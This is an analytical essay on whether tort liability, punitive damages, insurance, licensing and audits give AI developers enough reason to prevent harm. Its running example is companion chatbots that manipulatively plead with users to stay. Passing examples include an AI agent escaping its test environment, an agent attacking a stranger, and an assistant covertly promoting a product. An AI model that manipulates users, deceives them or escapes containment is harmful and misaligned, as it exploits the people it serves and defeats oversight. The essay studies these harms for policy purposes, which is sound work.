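Limited budgets also restrict which cases officials can pursue. The FTC has little more than a thousand employees to police advertising, privacy and mergers across the whole economy. A small state can afford to take on OpenAI by joining a shared lawsuit, but it then has less say over which harms the suit emphasises. If officials decide that nightly pleas from a companion chatbot aren't worth pursuing, the lonely man generally can't make them sue. If they sue and win, the penalties usually go to the state rather than to him.

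Most such cases also end without a ruling. The approach the states are using against OpenAI won $942 million from Meta, and Bernard and Hendrix describe the settlement Meta reached in August 2026 as a landmark. A settlement can change a product faster than a series of appeals, and it can include detailed terms that a judge would never order. But it binds only the companies that sign it, so if OpenAI settles with the states, other developers still won't know whether manipulation that causes no financial loss or harm to health is unlawful.

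## How far liability can make AI developers careful

A lawsuit can protect people who never take part in it, because a company that expects to pay whenever its chatbot hurts someone has a reason to fix the chatbot before anyone gets hurt. Some people therefore see liability as a backstop that will keep AI developers careful where regulation is absent or fails. Whether it does depends on how much of the harm a developer expects to pay for, and the resemblance test is only one of the things that reduce that amount.

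### A $30 million precaution

A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will buy every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, because paying for the harm would cost more. Officials don't have to work out which precautions are worthwhile, since the company usually knows its product better than they do. In practice, though, a developer pays for only part of the harm:

expected payment = harm × share that people can claim for × chance that a claim succeeds

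Suppose a developer's companion chatbots do $100 million of harm by pleading with users to stay. Users can claim for $40 million of it, such as subscriptions they bought because of the pleas. The other $60 million consists of lost evenings and neglected friendships, for which no court will award anything. If claims have a 50 percent chance of success, the developer expects to pay

$100 million × 0.4 × 0.5 = $20 million.

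Retraining the chatbots would cost $30 million and halve all the harm. Society would save $50 million, which makes retraining a good investment. But the developer's expected payment would fall only from $20 million to $10 million, so the developer would spend $30 million to save $10 million.

A legislature could try to correct this by multiplying the damages.

| Damages | Expected payment without retraining | Expected payment with retraining | Developer saves | Worth $30 million to the developer? |
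|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| Doubled | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | No |
| Tripled | $60 million | $30 million | $30 million | Breaks even |
| Five times | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |

Because half of the claims fail, the natural correction is to double damages. The developer then pays for all of the $40 million in claimable harm but none of the other $60 million. Damages would have to be five times the ordinary amount for the developer to pay for the full harm, and a multiplier that large distorts its choices. Each dollar of claimable harm it prevented would save it $2.50, so it would spend too much on preventing mistaken subscriptions and still nothing specifically on preventing lost evenings.

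Multiplying damages cannot encourage a developer to take a precaution that reduces only harm nobody can claim for. Suppose the developer could spend $30 million to stop the pleas to people who use the free version, preventing $50 million of the lost evenings. Those people have paid nothing, so they cannot claim, and the developer's expected payment in damages is the same whether or not it acts. Tripling the damages would triple that payment in both cases, so acting would still not reduce it.

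Developers can also look for precautions that reduce legal claims more than they reduce harm. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said that he went to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to write his name. This protected Hood from false statements and OpenAI from a lawsuit by him, but it did not make ChatGPT more accurate about anyone else.

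This model leaves out a developer's reputation, its employees' consciences and its fear of new laws, all of which can make it more careful than liability alone would. But the case for relying on liability is that it works even on a company that cares only about money.

### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

The hardest harm to claim for is a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to sue or no company able to pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation. He would let courts charge for these catastrophes beforehand by adding punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller accident of a related kind.

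Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, although no court could ever collect the $10 trillion. The same flaw in the agent will probably cause ten small accidents, each of which costs its victim $1 million. If a court adds $10 million in punitive damages to each award, and every victim sues and wins, the developer expects to pay

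10 × ($1 million + $10 million) = $110 million,

which equals the expected harm from the accidents and the catastrophe together. If better training would halve both risks for $30 million, the developer would save $55 million and would buy it.

The proposal fits the standing rules, because each victim has lost $1 million and so needs no common-law analogue. It could also deter some harms that people can't sue over. If a chatbot's pleading with users contributed to one person's death and wasted the evenings of thousands of others, punitive damages for the death could give the developer a reason to stop the chatbot from pleading with anyone.

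The weakness of this approach is that a developer could prevent most of the smaller accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a $5 million filter would block the particular mistakes behind nine of the ten accidents but leave the underlying flaw in place. The developer would avoid nine payments of $11 million, or $99 million in total. Better training would then save it only another $5.5 million, so it would have little reason to pay for that training, and the risk of catastrophe would be as high as before.

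Weil accepts that liability might lead companies to eliminate these warning shots without doing much about catastrophes. Weil's answer is to allow punitive damages only so far as the cheapest ways of preventing the accident would also reduce the larger risk. This condition can be written as a formula:

punitive damages per accident = *e* × expected catastrophic harm / expected number of accidents

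where *e* is the percentage by which the larger risk falls when the cheapest precautions reduce accidents by 1 percent. With the filter, *e* is zero, so the court would add nothing. If *e* were 0.1, it would add 0.1 × $100 million / 10, or $1 million.

That stops the court from overcharging for accidents that are weak evidence of catastrophic risk, but it gives up on the original aim in those cases. With only $1 million in punitive damages per accident, halving both risks would save the developer $10 million, so it would not spend $30 million on better training. Weil's proposal therefore works best where accidents and catastrophes share a cause, so that a developer can't address one without the other. An agent that escapes from its test environment is a plausible example, because better containment would prevent both small and large escapes, but a chatbot that makes false statements about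 a mayor is a poor example.

A jury would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe. If it chose 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages in each case would rise from $10 million to $100 million. Experts' estimates of the risks of AI differ by much more than a factor of ten.

The Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and in 2007 it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the case. A statute that announced the formula in advance would give developers the fair warning that the Court has said defendants deserve. It would not clearly satisfy the 2007 ruling, because the formula is meant to charge developers for endangering people outside the case.

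Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two gaps in current law: victims usually have to prove negligence, and punitive damages are rarely available. Weil says other scholars largely accept this description, and that most objections to the remedy come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or the politics. The filter problem would trouble even someone who took the risk entirely seriously.

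In the legal magazine Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung gave tort law a limited role as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on others. Liability does deal with that problem for harms that end in a successful claim, and the disagreement is about how many of the important harms do.

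### 559 opinions

Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on which AI harms reach federal judges. In *Visible to the Court*, they searched the US government's collection of federal court opinions for the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". After removing cases in which AI was not central, they had 559 opinions from 2006 to April 2026.

In 217 of these, AI mattered only to the legal process, usually because someone had filed a document written with it. The other 342 were disputes about AI itself:

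| Subject | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 |
| Discrimination and fairness | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |

Yu and colleagues then compared these subjects with nearly 1,000 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They found no clear legal counterpart for 261 incidents involving failures or limits of AI systems, or for 84 involving large-scale disinformation, surveillance or influence. These categories overlap heavily with diffuse misalignment harm and epistemic degradation, so the comparison supports the worry that such harms rarely reach court.

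Comparing AI incidents with court opinions doesn't show that 345 groups of victims had no remedy. The database sorts incidents by what went wrong, while lawyers sort cases by the rule the defendant broke. A car crash caused by faulty software is therefore a system failure in the database but negligence to a lawyer. Only one person matched the categories. Incidents and opinions are also different units, since one lawsuit can produce several opinions and one incident can affect millions of people.

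The two search terms miss some cases too. A judge may write about an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system", or mention AI only after the first ten pages, where Yu and colleagues did not look for it. Their search also left out state courts, where many of the suits over chatbots began, and disputes that ended in a settlement or arbitration without a written opinion. (The paper calculates some percentages from all 559 opinions and others from a smaller total, so its counts are safer to use.)

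Yu and colleagues observe that people harmed by a finished AI system often sue over how the developer collected data or advertised the product, because existing law gives them clearer claims on those grounds. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to be careful about data collection and advertising. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books, far more than any company has paid for making a chatbot manipulative.

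### A radio host in Georgia

Standing is only one reason so few of these harms lead to a successful claim. It mainly affects the second term of the formula, the share of harm that people can claim for. In the example of the pleading chatbots, retraining pays for itself only if the claimable share multiplied by the chance of success reaches 0.6. At present it is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If every court agreed to hear claims for the whole $100 million, but half of those claims failed, the product would be 0.5 and the developer still would not retrain.

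A claim can fail for reasons other than the resemblance test, as in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the output wrongly included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Walters sued for defamation in a Georgia state court, so the test was no obstacle, but in May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI. Walters lost because the journalist had not believed the accusation, OpenAI had warned users about mistakes, and Walters had shown neither fault on the company's part nor any loss.

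Tort law has its own requirement of harm. A negligence plaintiff must normally show an actual injury, and as Yu and colleagues note, a risk is not enough. Most states also restrict negligence claims for distress or lost money when the plaintiff has suffered no physical injury. Under these rules, a lonely man who sued over his lost evenings would probably fail even in a state court that does not apply the resemblance test.

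He would also have to say what the developer should have done differently and show that it would have prevented the pleas he received. This can be difficult because the same chatbot may answer the same message in different ways, so a developer can argue that a more carefully trained version might have sent the pleas too.

Negligence has one advantage as an incentive, which is that a careful company owes nothing. If a court recognised retraining as the reasonable precaution, the developer in the example would save its whole $20 million by retraining, not just half. That is still less than the $30 million retraining costs, though doubled damages would be enough to make it worthwhile. But courts look for precautions that other sensible companies already take, and for many problems with AI nobody has found a reliable one.

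In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, Weil proposes replacing negligence with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Weil compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts already apply strict liability to activities that are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when done carefully. Training the most advanced AI might qualify, since only a few companies do it. But this doctrine covers physical harm, so it would help the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital more than it would help a user manipulated by a chatbot.

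Some defendants can also claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which protects online platforms from most liability for what other people post. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to the software that recommended posts, and so never decided whether the recommendations had caused harm. The same immunity could stop suits over systems that spread false news before any judge considered who had suffered an injury.

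Chatbots have less protection under Section 230 because they write their own sentences. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) concluded in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that immunity depends on technical details, such as whether a system quotes other people's text or composes its own. They warned that the law could reward the wrong design. For example, a developer might prefer a search tool that repeats dangerous advice word for word to one that rewrites the advice and adds a mistake, because the first is easier to defend. Courts have since rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Stan counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI in June.

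Henderson and colleagues also point to the problem of state of mind. A politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was. A chatbot has no state of mind that a court will recognise, and its developer has usually never seen the statement. If a developer tests its chatbot for false accusations and finds some, a plaintiff can use the results as evidence of what the developer knew, which gives developers a reason not to test.

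Most people whom AI harms today therefore face bigger obstacles than standing. Those who were physically injured or lost money have standing but struggle to prove fault and causation. Those without such losses usually have no cause of action, because few statutes give them one. Standing would matter much more if Congress passed a law against manipulation and relied on users to enforce it.

### What was left of Character.AI

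A developer must also have the money to pay claims. In January 2026 Character Technologies agreed to settle five lawsuits over its companion chatbots, including the one Megan Garcia brought over her son's death, and on October 12 it filed for bankruptcy.

Lawsuits probably made Character Technologies more careful. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent, says that after families sued, the company added messages directing users to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Senators and regulators were also pressing the company, so the suits may not fully explain the changes. The changes fit the economic model because they mainly address the deaths and injuries of children, for which families can bring claims. They do much less for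 an adult whose chatbot pleads with him at bedtime.

Character Technologies' bankruptcy is weaker evidence that lawsuits can ruin an AI company. In a court filing, the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures, taken from reporting by 404 Media, that suggest costs were the main cause. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have been losing money even if nobody had sued.

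People with claims against Character.ai may recover little from its bankruptcy. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. Character.ai's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, an investor-backed company, won the app with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to Character.ai's technology. Only $24.7 million of the bid for the app is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A judge will consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

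Character Technologies is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to Character.ai's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, the buyer would keep the app running but would usually not be responsible for what the chatbots did before the sale. Someone the chatbots hurt in 2025 would have to share the proceeds with the other creditors, after secured lenders had been paid.

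This weakens the incentive to be careful long before a company fails. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to lose only

0.01 × $50 million = $500,000.

The company would not pay $1 million to remove the danger completely. The punitive damages Weil proposes would not help, because a company that can't pay compensation can't pay a larger sum either. Families can sometimes sue a richer defendant. Garcia also sued Google, which had rehired the founders of Character Technologies, and Google joined the settlement. But even the largest companies could not pay for the worst disasters their own executives describe.

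### Europe's list

European law has no resemblance test. The European Union's new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and victims do not have to prove negligence. If a case is too technically complex for a victim to prove a defect or its effects, a judge can presume them once the victim shows that they are likely. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence.

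These rules remove several of the obstacles that American plaintiffs face. But the directive covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. The table compares the directive's coverage with the likely results in an American federal court, assuming Congress had given each person a right to sue.

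| Person | Concrete injury in a US federal court? | Damage under the EU directive? |
|---|---|---|
| User whose private files an AI agent deletes | Yes | Yes |
| Buyer of a $180 air purifier that an assistant covertly promoted | Probably | No |
| Lonely man who loses his evenings to a pleading chatbot | Uncertain | Only if a doctor would recognise a psychological injury |
| Recipient of a month of needless AI e-mail | Probably | No |
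| Voter whose mind a hidden sponsor changed | Probably not | No |
| Resident who no longer trusts her school's notices | No | No |

The directive limits claims for money more strictly than *TransUnion* does, although the buyer might get a refund under a separate European law on unfair commercial practices. The directive would not help the voter or the resident. Abolishing the resemblance test would therefore bring their harms into court only if legislators also chose to cover them. European legislators can add harms to the directive's list, but Congress can't expand Article III.

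European data-protection law is more open to claims for intangible harm. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings and inferred that one man was likely to favour a far-right party. It didn't share this with anyone else, but he was upset and sought €1,000 in compensation. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a claimant must have suffered harm, not just a breach of the law, but that the harm doesn't have to meet any threshold of seriousness. It left the Austrian courts to decide whether he had suffered any. His position was close to that of the 6,332 consumers in *TransUnion*, except that he knew what the file said. A European judge would ask whether he had really been upset, without requiring his distress to resemble a traditionally recognised harm.

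### Checking before anyone is hurt

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell set out when safety rules work better than liability. Rules have the advantage if the company may be unable to pay for the harm, or may never be sued because the harm is spread thinly or hard to trace. Liability has the advantage if companies know much more than officials about the risks, and it saves money because courts act only after something goes wrong. Many AI harms meet both of the conditions that favor rules, but they also meet the condition about companies' knowledge, which favors liability.

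A licensing system would let officials require a precaution before a developer releases its product. In the example, they could order the $30 million retraining because it prevents $50 million of harm, whether or not anyone could sue. Licensing is the most direct answer to harm that nobody can sue over. The EU's AI Act already addresses some of this harm by prohibiting AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the ban even if no user complains.

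But officials would have to know that the retraining works. If it prevented only $20 million of harm, they would have wasted $10 million, and a company that has to pay for its own mistakes is more likely to find that out. Officials would also have to keep their rules current. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that rules written for particular models go out of date as developers change how they build them.

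Ball proposes private certification instead. The government would authorise several competing bodies to check developers' safety practices. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Because the protection covers only misuse, someone could still sue over an agent that attacked a stranger without being told to, or over a chatbot whose developer had trained it to plead.

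Few developers would join this scheme unless certification cost them less than the liability it replaces. If the $20 million that a developer expects to pay all came from claims over misuse, the developer would not spend $30 million on certification to avoid them. Making people's claims more likely to succeed would make certification more attractive. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, which the scheme would need because developers would choose their own examiners.

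Compulsory insurance would deal with developers that can't pay. Weil's proposal now includes it, and the required cover would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of a talk by Weil (Harvard College, 2026). An insurer that covered the whole $5 billion in the earlier example would charge at least $50 million for a 1 percent risk. If it could verify that the developer had removed the danger, it would charge far less, so the $1 million precaution would save the developer money. Nuclear power offers a partial model. American operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, but the law caps what the industry pays.

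Insurers may not be willing to sell such a policy. They set prices from past losses, and there have been few large ones from AI. In late 2025 several big American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A requirement to buy insurance that nobody offers would amount to a ban, although a government could provide the coverage itself. Insurers also set premiums based only on claims that people can win, so the premium for the pleading chatbots would reflect the same $20 million and not the lost evenings.

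Audits can measure some of what insurance leaves out, because an auditor doesn't need an injured plaintiff. A tester could say goodnight to a companion chatbot a thousand times, count how often it pleads with the user to stay, and repeat the test after the developer retrains it. A tester with access to the company's instructions could also find a hidden sponsor that no user would notice. A licensing authority could limit how often the chatbot pleads, and the developer would have to meet that limit on the free version too. Damage to shared knowledge would be much harder to test for. An auditor can check how often an AI search tool invents a school closure, but not how many invented closures it takes before a town stops believing real ones.
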